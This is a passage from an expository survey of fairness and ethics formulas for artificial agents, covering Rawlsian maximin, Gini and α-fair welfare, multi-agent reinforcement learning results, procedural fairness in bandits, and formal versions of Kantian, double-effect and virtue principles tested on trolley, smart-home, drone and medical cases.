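Rawls proposed the difference principle for what he called the basic structure of society (its main institutions, such as the constitution, property law and the organisation of the economy), not for each thing people do. The principle comes last in his theory, after equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and no rise in income can justify giving up a basic liberty. A formula with one number per person can't express that order, since a large enough gain in berries will make up for any loss of freedom that the number includes. Rawls measured advantage by what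 he called primary goods, which include rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect, and he looked at what people in the least advantaged class could expect over a whole life. He avoided calling the difference principle "maximin" because economists already used that name for a rule about choosing under uncertainty.

In the garden, a follower of Rawls would first ask whether different rules about who may harvest which allotment would leave the poorest class of gardeners better off over their lives. The berry agents instead apply the minimum to single actions.

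This matters because Rawls's arguments may not carry over to single actions. He asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device to defend utilitarianism. If you had an equal chance of being any of the four gardeners, your expected score would be 8 in A, 6.5 in B and 4 in C, so you might well choose A. Rawls replied that people behind the veil have no basis for assuming equal chances, and that they are choosing once, for life, and can't undo a bad result. A decision about one berry has small stakes and recurs a few steps later, so taking the better average looks much more reasonable there. Rawls answered cases like the tenth of a point by saying that the difference principle isn't meant for such small-scale choices and that real institutions rarely present them. That answer doesn't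 defend an agent that applies maximin to every action, though its designer may have other good reasons for using maximin.

### Equality and levelling down

An egalitarian can measure inequality by the total distance from the average, D = Σ|uᵢ − m|, and choose the allocation with the least. A more common measure is the Gini index,

G = ΣᵢΣⱼ|uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n²m),

where the double sum takes every pair of people in both orders. In A, Dev is 8 points from each of three people, so the sum is 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 and G = 48 / (2 × 16 × 8) = 0.1875.

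The Gini index changes in some cases where D does not. If the scores are (10, 8, 4, 2) and the first person gives a point to the second, the Gini index falls, but D stays at 12 because both people remain above the average. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) calls the index by far the most popular measure of this kind, but notes that it is nonlinear, which can make the best allocation harder to compute.

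Both measures pick C, though every person is better off in B. A strict egalitarian, who cares only about equality, has to say that making everyone worse off can be an improvement. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. In the kidney exchange, an allocation in which nobody gets a kidney has a Gini index of 0, the best possible score. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that researchers have adopted strict egalitarianism by default, and that enforcing equality between groups has in practice led to avoidable harm for everyone involved.

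Most egalitarians can escape the objection by valuing well-being as well. With W = Σuᵢ − λD, where λ is the importance of equality, B ranks first when λ is between 2/3 and 10/3, A ranks first below that range, and C ranks first above it. Someone using this formula can say that C is better than B in one respect but worse overall. Critics may reply that C isn't better in any respect, because it is better for nobody. The philosopher Campbell Brown has challenged these critics to explain what they mean by "better in a respect", since the objection depends on the meaning of that phrase.

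Other egalitarians would reject the whole calculation. Woodgate and Ajmeri note that an egalitarian may object less to an unequal state of affairs than to how it came about, and neither D nor G includes that history.

### Between the sum and the minimum

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, require a fair formula to meet three conditions. Efficiency requires an allocation that is better for everyone to score higher. Impartiality requires that swapping two people's levels of well-being make no difference to the score. The Pigou-Dalton principle requires W to rise when a better-off person gives some well-being to a worse-off person without ending up the worse off of the two. The sum fails the Pigou-Dalton principle because a transfer leaves it unchanged. The minimum also fails it, because a transfer that doesn't reach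 the worst-off person leaves the minimum unchanged. D and G fail efficiency.

Prioritarian formulas meet all three. They have the form W = Σg(uᵢ), where g rises at a decreasing rate, as the square root does. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians don't object to inequality as such, so they never favour levelling down. Woodgate and Ajmeri's 2022 draft put prioritarianism and maximin under one heading, but the two can rank outcomes differently. With the square root, A scores 10.9 and B 10.2, so the gains of three well-off people outweigh Dev's loss, which could never happen under maximin.

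The α-fair formulas are a prioritarian family with an adjustable degree of priority. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) gives them as

W = Σuᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or W = Σ log uᵢ when α = 1.

Setting α to 0 gives the utilitarian sum. The formula weights a very small gain for someone with score u by 1/u^α, so in allocation A such a gain for Dev counts 5^α times as much as the same gain for Ana. This is 5 times as much at α = 1, 25 times at α = 2, and nearly 10 million times at α = 10. As α goes to infinity, the worst-off person's interests outweigh everyone else's and the formula becomes maximin.

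In the example, the choice switches from A to B when α reaches about 1.16. From about 2.8, the formula also ranks C above A, but it does not rank C above B for any value of α.

The mathematics does not determine which α is right. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* mentions justifications from axioms and theories of bargaining, but a designer who accepts them still has to choose a value for α. *Operational Research* describes rules that instead combine the sum and maximin through a threshold, for example by maximising the sum until inequality becomes unacceptable. It suggests that such a threshold may be easier to interpret in practice than α.

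The choice of zero also affects the ranking. If everyone's score rises by 5, A becomes (15, 15, 15, 7) and B becomes (12, 12, 12, 10). At α = 2 the formula now ranks A higher (−0.343 against −0.350), even though the gaps between people are unchanged. A designer who shifts a scale to avoid negative numbers may therefore change which outcome counts as morally better without noticing.

At α = 1 the formula gives the same ranking as the *Nash product*, W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. Under this product, proportional gains and losses determine the ranking. Moving from A to B multiplies Dev's score by 2.5 and each of the other three by 0.7, which multiplies the product by 2.5 × 0.7³, or about 0.86. This is less than 1, so A still ranks above B.

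A practical advantage of the product is that the designer doesn't need to know whether a point means the same for Dev as for Ana. If we measure Dev's well-being in units a tenth the size, his scores become 20 and 50, both products rise tenfold, and the ranking stays the same. But the designer does need a meaningful zero for each person, which in bargaining theory is what that person gets if there is no deal. If anyone scores zero, the whole product is zero, however well or badly the others are doing.

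Adding options can also leave some people worse off under Nash's rule. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule was a response to this. It gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have had, and makes that fraction as large as possible. None of the three allocations here gives everyone the same fraction. But Dev's best possible score is 5 and everyone else's is 10, so the smallest fraction anyone gets is 40% in A and C and 70% in B.

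The *generalised Gini function* weights people by rank instead of by score:

W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎,

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest score, u₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on, and the weights get smaller along the list and add up to 1. For these allocations, B beats A exactly when the lowest score carries more than half of the total weight. The table uses weights in the ratio 8:4:2:1, which put 53% on the lowest. The ratio 7:5:3:1 puts 44% there and picks A, with 6.5 against 6.1. Those last weights give the same result as multiplying the average score by 1 − G, which shows how the function relates to the ordinary Gini index. Unlike the index, it never levels down.

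### Training agents on α-fairness

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) uses the α-fair formula as the shared goal of a group of learning agents. Each agent's score is the total reward it can expect from the starting state, plus a small constant (0.1 in the experiments) that keeps the scores positive. The agents update their policies one after another, in random order. Each agent looks for a change that would improve the weighted total of everyone's expected gains, given what the agents before it have just changed, with a penalty for changing its policy too much at once. The weights are the 1/u^α from above, so a gain for an agent that is doing badly counts for more.

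Xu and colleagues prove that under an idealised version of this procedure, the fairness score never falls from one round to the next and converges. They also prove that any combination of policies the process keeps returning to is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could raise the shared score by changing its own policy alone. Several agents might still be able to raise it by changing their policies together. The theorem assumes that all the agents have the same goal, so it doesn't show that selfish agents would keep to a fair arrangement. The proof also assumes positive, bounded rewards and exact calculations, whereas the two algorithms they ran, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO, rely on approximations.

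Xu and colleagues tested these algorithms in two simulated worlds with α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In Common Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy picking ruins the crop. In CleanUp, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning the river. The researchers measured the number of apples eaten and the Gini index of the agents' rewards. In Common Harvest, agents trained with the fair algorithms ate slightly more apples than those trained to maximise the plain sum, and shared them more equally. Fairness therefore did not visibly reduce the total there, whereas in the garden example moving from A to B loses 6 points. In both worlds, rewards were generally more equal when α was higher. The exception in Common Harvest was α-fair HAPPO at 1.5, and the researchers attribute this to the difficulty of tuning it.

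The new algorithms compare less well with FMAPPO, an earlier fair algorithm that uses the formula with α = 1. No such theorem supports FMAPPO, yet it equalled α-fair HATRPO in Common Harvest and seemed better than both new algorithms in CleanUp. Small differences are hard to judge because the graphs show how much each result varied during training, not between separately trained groups.

Training became unstable when α was above 1. The formula then gives so little weight to successful agents that the group's learning depends on whichever agent learns worst, and if that agent gets stuck, everyone's updates become erratic. In the garden example, B wins only when α is 1.16 or higher, so the values of α that would help Dev also make training unstable.

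### One decision or many

The formulas don't specify what period the scores should cover. Siddique and colleagues give an example with two users, the first of whom has already received 10 and the second nothing. One action would give 10 to the second user and nothing to the first, and another would give each of them 5. With generalised Gini weights of 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the other, the equal split scores 5 and the first action scores 2 if the agent counts only future rewards. If it also counts past rewards, the first action leaves both users with 10 and scores 10, while the equal split scores 7.

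In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) describe two players who want to go out together, one preferring a film and the other a ballet. The leader chooses and gets 2 points, while the follower gets 1. If each evening is judged separately, maximin ranks the two possible leaders equally, because the follower gets 1 point either way. Over ten evenings, a permanent leader would get 20 points and the follower 10, while taking turns would give them 15 each.

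A similar question arises when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the gardeners choose A but draw lots for who gets the 2 points. Each of them can then expect 8, so every formula in the table that uses expected scores will rate the lottery above B, and the egalitarian measures will rate it as perfectly equal, even though one gardener still ends up with 2. Siddique and colleagues prove that random policies can score at least as high on fairness as any deterministic policy, but they apply the formula to expected rewards. A designer who cares about what people actually end up with has to apply it to the final results, and may reach the opposite verdict.

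### Envy and contribution

Two further principles need more than a list of scores. *Envy-freeness* requires that vᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Sⱼ) for all people i and j, where Sᵢ is person i's share and vᵢ measures how much i values a share. If A, B and C come from dividing up berries that everyone likes equally, only C is envy-free. Suppose instead that in A Dev has a bed of herbs, which he values at 2, and the others have plots of berry bushes, each of which he would value at 1. He then envies nobody, and A passes the test even though he is by far the worst off. The formula leaves out whether anyone's share is enough to live on.

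Envy-freeness may also be impossible. If two people want the only berry, the one who goes without will envy the other. Researchers therefore use weaker versions, such as envy-freeness up to one item, which allows envy if removing a single item from the other person's share would end it, so either person may receive the berry.

*Proportionality to contribution* sets person i's share of a total X at

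xᵢ = X × cᵢ / Σcⱼ,

where cᵢ is what the person contributed. If we let the scores stand for shares and the four people contributed equally, C fits exactly. If their contributions were in the ratio 10:10:10:2, A fits exactly and Dev has no complaint. The formula thus supplies the history that the Gini index lacks. But it fixes only the ratios between people, so it is as satisfied with (5, 5, 5, 1) as with A.

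### An equal say in the decision

All these principles judge what people end up with. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that fairness also depends on who gets a say. They cite a woman who went to court over a traffic ticket with evidence she thought compelling. The judge dismissed the case without hearing her, and she left angry although she had won. Caiata and colleagues also draw on Rawls, but they use his idea of pure procedural justice, in which any result of a fair procedure is fair.

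Their setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with uncertain rewards. Each choice gives every agent a reward, but the amounts differ between agents. A policy assigns a probability to each arm. It is procedurally fair if the total probability can be split into equal parts, one for each agent, with each agent's part going entirely to its favourite arm or arms. To find such a policy, Caiata and colleagues use the Nash product again, but they multiply the agents' *decision shares* (the total probability of each agent's favourite arms) instead of their well-being.

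In the garden, Ana, Ben and Cho like A best and Dev likes B best. A procedurally fair policy picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The expected scores are 9.25 each for Ana, Ben and Cho, and 2.75 for Dev. Dev has an equal say in the decision, but his expected score is much lower than the 5 points he would get under maximin.

Caiata and colleagues prove that in some situations no policy can be both procedurally fair and utilitarian, or both procedurally fair and as equal as possible. In one of their examples, agent 1 gets a reward of 1 from the first arm and 0.99 from the second, while agent 2 gets 0 from the first and 1 from the second. Maximising either the sum or the Nash product means always choosing the second arm. A procedurally fair policy must choose each arm half the time, which raises agent 1's expected reward from 0.99 to 0.995 and cuts agent 2's from 1 to 0.5.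 Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they treat representation as valuable in itself. Their definition also makes influence non-transferable, which rules out a compromise where agent 1 gives up its say and accepts a nearly perfect second choice. Many people would happily make that trade, and it is hard to see how forbidding it respects them more.

The average loss of total reward was much smaller in their simulations. Across 7,776 artificial cases with two to ten agents, procedurally fair policies achieved 97% of the greatest possible total reward and scored 0.98 out of 1 for equality. Utilitarian policies, which maximise the sum of rewards, scored only 0.78 for procedural fairness, and policies that maximise the Nash product scored 0.82. In a test based on 50 real people's rankings of four options, the procedurally fair policy achieved 90% of the greatest possible total, and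 the utilitarian policy's score for procedural fairness fell to 0.38.

Caiata and colleagues conclude that their policy strikes the best balance of the three measures. But in the simulations, the Nash product did just as well on equality and got almost all of the possible total, so their policy is better only for someone who already counts an equal say as a goal. That say is also limited, because the program infers each agent's favourite from the rewards it observes and assigns the probability on the agent's behalf, without anyone having to listen to anyone else. A share of a lottery wouldn't have given the woman in the courtroom what she wanted, which was for the judge to hear her evidence.

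## Duties, intentions and character as tests of an action

Suppose an agent in the berry garden borrows a berry and promises to return one tomorrow, though it has no plan to do so. Under a formula that ranks outcomes, the lie is wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. Many people think it is wrong even if nobody is worse off, and theories of duty, intention and character are attempts to explain why. These theories don't supply a quantity to maximise, so designers have mostly turned them into tests that an action passes or fails.

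### What if everyone did that?

Kim and colleagues turn Kant's demand for rules that everyone could follow into a procedure. The agent states what it will do and why. It then supposes that everyone with those reasons does the same, and checks whether it could still act on those reasons in that world.

Their example is a man who steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole under those conditions, shops would install better security and he could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. Borrowing the berry on a false promise fails in the same way, because nobody would lend if promises meant nothing. The objection is that the thief and the liar rely on other people not doing what they do, not that widespread theft or lying would have bad results.

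In symbols, the plan "when C holds, do A" passes for agent a only if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ).

The ∀x part means that everyone takes the reasons C to justify the action A. The rest of the bracket means that the agent still has those reasons and acts on them. P means that all of this can physically happen together, and ◇ₐ means that the agent can rationally believe that it can. Whether a plan satisfies the formula is a question of fact. For a plan to steal from shops, a designer might settle it by asking shopkeepers how they would respond to constant theft.

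The verdict depends heavily on how the agent describes its plan. Suppose the software controlling an ambulance uses the siren whenever that would shorten the trip. If every ambulance did this, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and using one would no longer save time. If the plan also requires that a patient's life be in danger, it will probably pass, because sirens would stay rare enough for drivers to respect them.

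A thief can try the same trick by saying that he steals only on Tuesdays, from shops with green doors. So few thefts would meet this description that no shop would change its security, and his plan would pass the test. Kim and colleagues rule this out by requiring the most general set of conditions that the agent takes as justifying the act. If the thief would steal just as readily from a shop with a red door, the colour of the door isn't one of his reasons.

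That deals with irrelevant details, but relevant ones can narrow a plan too. Kim and colleagues mention in a footnote that a real thief may also care whether the shop can easily bear the loss and whether an employee will get the blame. A scrupulous thief could have a plan so narrow that shops would never notice if everyone adopted it. His theft would then pass the generalisation test, and only the other two principles, utility and respect for autonomy, could rule it out.

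It is also unclear what a machine "takes as justifying" its action. Kim and colleagues conclude that the part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions must consist of explicit if-then rules. They add that engineers can extract approximate rules from a system that learned its behaviour. But such a rule would describe what the system does in which circumstances, and those circumstances might well include details that don't justify the action, such as the colour of a door.

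Some unkind behaviour passes the test easily. An agent that keeps all its berries because it may want them later can still do so if everyone else hoards too. Kant also argued that nobody could *will* a world without help, because everyone may need it, but the formula has no step that checks for this. Asking "What if everyone did that?" can also help a group fix a coordination failure, but here the question tests only whether one agent's reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them.

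Descriptions matter for the autonomy principle as well. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car with a second car close behind. Braking might cause a crash, but the driver can rationally believe that it might not, so braking is compatible with the plans of the person behind. Failing to brake isn't compatible with the pedestrian's plans, so the driver must brake. This seems right, but the formula depends only on whether avoiding a crash is possible, and would give the same answer if the chance of avoiding it were one in a hundred. It would also no longer rule out driving on if the pedestrian had a similar chance of jumping clear.

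### Duties as labels, harms as causes

Most programs called deontological simply look up verdicts that their designers have already reached. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) gives each action a number for its intrinsic moral value and permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative number. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) labels each decision good, neutral or bad. This approach is useful for enforcing a duty but doesn't help in working out what the duties are.

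A program can do more if it works out causes itself. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) criticise an earlier program in which the programmer had to state that an act was an intentional killing. Their program simulates an action's consequences event by event, and a rule against killing forbids any action that leads to a killing, whether directly or through later events.

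Lindner and colleagues find causes by asking what would have happened otherwise. To apply their "do no harm" principle, they take each harm that exists at the end of a plan and check whether it would still exist if some of the plan's actions were left out. If leaving out any set of actions removes the harm, the plan caused it and is impermissible.

They test their principles on two well-known cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

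| Principle | Pull the switch | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology, by labels | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Utilitarianism | Required | Required | Forbidden |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimov's first law | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Isaac Asimov's fictional law forbids robots from injuring people or letting them come to harm through inaction. In a dilemma where somebody dies whatever a bystander does, and whoever dies would have lived had the bystander chosen differently, the law permits none of the bystander's options. An agent governed only by this law would need another rule for choosing among forbidden options.

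Leaving out an agent's actions and checking whether the harm still happens is a good way to find causes when there is one agent, but it can fail with two. Suppose either of two doses of poison on a bush would kill a neighbour. If one agent applies both doses, the program detects the cause, because the neighbour survives when both are left out. If two agents apply one dose each, and each treats the other's dose as a fixed event, the neighbour dies even when an agent's own dose is left out, so both plans pass.

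Some of these principles take far more computation than others. To check labels, a program only has to look at each action once. To check for harm, it may have to consider a great many versions of the plan, since a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), Lindner's group found that judging plans by harm avoidance is co-NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Judging plans by utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still, because the program must compare the plan's result with everything any other plan could have achieved.

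### Harm as a means

Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push a man in front of it to save the five, though each act kills one person and saves five. The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to justify this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than necessary. In a more recent example, two bomber pilots are about to drop bombs that will kill the same number of civilians. One wants the deaths in order to demoralise the enemy, while the other is aiming at a military target and foresees the deaths as a side effect. According to the doctrine, only the second pilot may go ahead.

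Lindner and colleagues give five conditions for a permissible action:

1. The action is good or neutral in itself.
2. The agent intends some good consequence.
3. The agent intends no bad consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to the agent's goal.
5. The good consequences sufficiently outweigh the bad ones.

Pulling the switch satisfies all five conditions. The death of the man on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue, since the five people would be just as safe if he jumped clear. Pushing the man off the bridge fails the fourth condition because his body is what stops the trolley. It also fails the first, since Lindner and colleagues label pushing as bad in itself.

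Formal versions of the doctrine of double effect differ on how far an action's benefits must outweigh its harm. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) requires a significant margin, whereas Lindner and colleagues require only that the benefits exceed the harm. Diverting a trolley from five people to four could therefore meet the second requirement but not the first.

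Intentions are harder to program than sums. Berreby and colleagues avoid the problem by merging the conditions about intentions and means. Their program forbids an action if it leads to a bad event that leads to a good one, on the grounds that using something as a means amounts to intending it. Even if that is true, people also intend things that aren't means to anything else. A doctor who gives a risky drug because he hopes some of his patients will die would pass this test, as long as the deaths didn't lead to a good event. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that they handle intention only implicitly.

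Alternatively, somebody can list what each action is intended to achieve. If the designer asks ordinary people for these lists, their moral views may affect their answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes research by Joshua Knobe which found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. For example, someone who diverts a trolley onto a man seems merely to foresee his death if the aim is to save five people, but to intend it if the aim is to save a rare wildflower. A program that learned intentions from such answers would be learning people's moral verdicts and then using them as evidence for its own.

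### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a simulated smart home that was given the doctrine of double effect. When there is a fire at night, the home can turn on the lights and tell people to leave, but they can find their way out only if the lights are on. Getting everyone to safety is worth 10, and having the lights on is worth −1 because it uses electricity.

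The home refused to carry out the evacuation because the plan broke two conditions. The lights being on was a bad consequence, but it let people see, leave and reach safety, so the plan broke the condition against using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. It also broke the condition about intentions, since the designers had listed the lights being on as something the home intends. An action has to meet every condition, so the total of 9 in favour of evacuating made no difference.

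Dennis and Fisher's group couldn't agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further effect of the lights being on. The light is then neutral and the electricity use is a side effect, so the home is permitted to evacuate. As with the ambulance and its siren, only the description has changed.

They conclude that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a system's values and rules, because many people, especially those not trained to trace the logical consequences of such systems, could read this model and miss the problem. They recommend also checking what the system will do in particular scenarios. Here they used a model checker, a program that works through every possible run of a system, to try to establish that the home always evacuates when there is a fire.

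### A drone between a missile and some civilians

Bonnemains and colleagues apply three principles to a military case. A drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before it arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile, which protects the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the launcher able to attack the factory. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, in which case the missile will harm the civilians.

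Their utilitarian program gives no verdict without a rule for comparing people with property. Once they add the rule that any human good outranks any material good, it accepts blocking the missile and rejects carrying on. Their deontological program accepts both decisions because they labelled both good.

Under the doctrine of double effect, the drone may not block the missile, because its own destruction is bad and is the means of saving the civilians. Carrying on with its attack on the launcher meets the doctrine's first conditions, since harming the civilians does not help destroy the launcher, so whether it is permitted depends on proportionality. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the harm to the civilians is proportionate to protecting the factory but not to keeping the drone intact. The drone may therefore carry on if each harm needs only one benefit that justifies it, but not if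 every benefit must be large enough to justify some harm, because its own survival is too small a benefit. The second rule is hard to defend, because it would have allowed the drone to carry on if protecting the factory had been the only benefit.

So the program forbids a drone to sacrifice itself to save civilians, and under one version of proportionality it allows the drone to let the missile hit them. Bonnemains and colleagues themselves ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when human life is at stake.

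In a standard example of permissible self-sacrifice, a soldier throws himself on a grenade. Defenders of double effect say that he intends to shield his comrades and merely foresees his death. Similarly, we could call the drone's position in the missile's path the means and its destruction a side effect. But philosophers have struggled to say when a harm is close enough to the means to count as part of it. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended to harm him. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) accepts that the standard doctrine can't account for self-sacrifice and uses an extended version that can.

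A simpler explanation of what went wrong with both the drone and the house is that their designers gave every cost a negative value, then treated everything with a negative value as an evil that nobody may use as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the doctrine doesn't forbid all harmful means. A surgeon may amputate a leg to save a life, and a dentist may ask a patient to say where it hurts. The traditional absolute ban concerns grave harms such as killing an innocent person. If the conditions about intentions and means covered only these harms, the loss of the drone would no longer rule out blocking the missile, and the cost of the lights would no longer rule out the evacuation. The designer would have to decide which harms are grave, but that seems easier than deciding whether the electricity belongs before or after the light.

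### Three treatments and eight principles

Berreby and colleagues compare more principles using a medical case. A doctor can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The other patients stay as they are. But 30 of Gamma's cures also require an organ from one of the patients it kills.

The program evaluates the treatments twice. In the first run, the doctor values helpfulness, so a cure counts as good, a death as bad and no change as neither. In the second, the doctor values respect for the right to life, so any patient's survival counts as good.

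| Principle | Permitted, judged by helpfulness | Permitted, judged by the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid purely harmful actions | All three | All three |
| Choose the least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits must at least equal costs | Beta, Gamma | All three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | All three | All three |
| A code that forbids killing | None | None |
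| Kant: people as ends in themselves | None | None |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

The act utilitarian chooses Gamma, the deadliest treatment, if utility is cures minus deaths, which gives −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. If utility is survivors minus deaths, the values are 60, 50 and 40, and the choice switches to Alpha, the least deadly. Double effect is less sensitive to the choice of measure. Gamma is impermissible under both because the deaths supply the organs, but the verdict on Alpha changes because double effect includes a comparison of benefits and costs.

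The Kantian result comes from an odd rule in Berreby and colleagues' program. The rule forbids any action that leads to an event involving people unless that event was the action's aim, whereas Kant's formula forbids treating people merely as means. The doctor's only aim is to cure, and the program counts patients whose condition doesn't change as "involved". A treatment that cured 99 people and left one unchanged would therefore break the rule, even though nobody had used that patient for anything. Berreby and colleagues say their translation of these principles into logic is one of many possible, and a designer who wants an agent to respect Kant's formula should look for another.

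### Character

Virtue ethics is poorly suited to testing single actions. Bonnemains and colleagues leave it out of their model partly because one generous act doesn't make a person generous. Designers who want to include it can have an agent learn from good examples, or define the virtues and program them into the agent.

In the first approach, a program would watch an exemplar and generalise from what it does. This has a basis in philosophy, since Linda Zagzebski and others hold that we learn what virtue is from people we admire. Suppose the program sees Ana's agent throw a berry to Cho's agent on three occasions, each time when Cho's agent was the hungriest. It might learn to feed the hungriest agent, or it might learn to feed Cho's agent. More examples would let the program distinguish these rules, but not whether an agent gives because its neighbour is hungry or for the sake of its reputation,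 if both motives lead to giving on the same occasions. That difference is crucial to a virtue ethicist. As with any learning from good behaviour, somebody must also first decide whose behaviour is good.

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, take the second approach. They link each value to the actions that support it in given circumstances. For example, giving to a poor agent supports generosity. Under a moral rule such as "being generous is good", all such actions then count as good. This approach is easy to inspect and covers more cases than a list of specific duties would.

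But generosity has become a property of actions instead of agents. A designer could partly fix this by recording, for example, how often an agent gave when it had the chance. Virtue ethicists would still ask whether the agent gave for the right reasons, and whether it could tell when giving was a mistake, as when its neighbour will only throw the berry away. A fixed link between giving and generosity leaves out this second ability, which Aristotle called practical wisdom and considered necessary for any virtue to be complete.

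### Judging another agent

Cointe and colleagues designed their model mainly so that agents could judge each other. An agent choosing a partner, or deciding whether to punish someone, needs to judge what others do as well as its own options.

The agent uses its desires and its beliefs about the situation to work out which actions are possible and which would satisfy its desires. It then uses its values and moral rules to judge which actions are good. Finally, it applies several ethical principles to the results and selects the right action using an order of preference among the principles. The right action can be one the agent judges bad. For example, stealing an apple may be bad by an agent's moral rules but still right for a starving orphan.

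The first example is Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. Someone is hiding in your house from a killer, who asks you where they are and threatens to kill you if you don't cooperate. Your moral rules are to prevent murder and not to lie, and you would like to avoid trouble. You can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. You rank the principle of double effect first, then avoiding whatever a moral rule forbids, and last doing whatever some rule or desire supports. Telling the truth satisfies the first and third principles, and lying satisfies only the third. Refusing satisfies all three, so you refuse.

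Telling a killer where to find his victim satisfies double effect, which is strange, and the paper doesn't explain why. Bonnemains and colleagues object that the model doesn't show how to determine whether an action is right and ignores what the action causes. Cointe and colleagues concede that their principles need more precise definitions. They contribute a structure that such principles would fit into.

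To judge another agent's action, an agent runs the same process and checks whether the action is among those the process selects. It can use its own beliefs and values or borrow some of the other agent's. Cointe and colleagues illustrate this with a program about Robin Hood, who believes that Paul is the only poor person around and concludes from his principles that he should give to Paul. When he learns that Little John has given to Peter, he first judges "blind", using only his own beliefs, and finds the gift unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and when Robin repeats the judgement with those beliefs in place of his own, he finds the gift ethical.

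A judge can also use the other agent's moral rules or ethical principles instead of its own. We use another's moral rules, for example, when we ask whether a doctor has followed the medical code. With full information about the other agent, the judge can reproduce that agent's whole process of judgement.

More information doesn't always lead to a better judgement. Suppose Prince John sincerely believes that it is good to tax the poor. If Robin adopts all of Prince John's beliefs, rules and principles, he will find that the prince acted rightly, because he is only checking whether the prince was consistent. Adopting only the prince's beliefs about the facts, while keeping his own rules and principles, seems closest to what we usually mean by a fair judgement, because it excuses honest mistakes about the facts without excusing bad values. But this is still too lenient towards an agent that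 could easily have found out the truth.

The model also makes large assumptions about what agents know of each other. They must all give the same meanings to the names of values and to terms such as "moral" and "immoral". Cointe and colleagues leave open whether an agent is told another's beliefs and principles or works them out, and an agent that expects to be judged has a motive to misreport them. The judge also does not examine the other agent's motives. If Little John gave to Peter only to impress Marian, he would get the same verdict, because the judge checks only whether the action is on the list of right actions.

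### Arguing about the rules

Agents that judge each other by different standards may want to agree on common ones. *Dialogues on Moral Theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure for this. It defines a "moral theory" as a set of rules with an order of priority for when the rules conflict. In each round the agents propose theories, and a fixed choice rule selects one to replace the current theory. The process ends when no agent has anything more to propose.

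Governatori and colleagues assume that each theory has a known utility for every agent so that the proposals can be compared. In their example, agent 1 earns a high salary, agent 2 is rich from evading tax and agent 3 is poor.

| Theory | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Subsidies for the poor, severe punishment for evasion | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
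| Subsidies for the poor, shorter sentences for evasion | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| An amnesty for tax evaders | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

A choice rule that maximises the total selects severe punishment, and maximin selects shorter sentences. Governatori and colleagues say that a third rule, Pareto choice, selects the amnesty. But by their definition, a theory is Pareto optimal if no other makes someone better off without making anyone worse off, and all three proposals meet that standard. Only the amnesty leaves nobody worse off than under the current rules.

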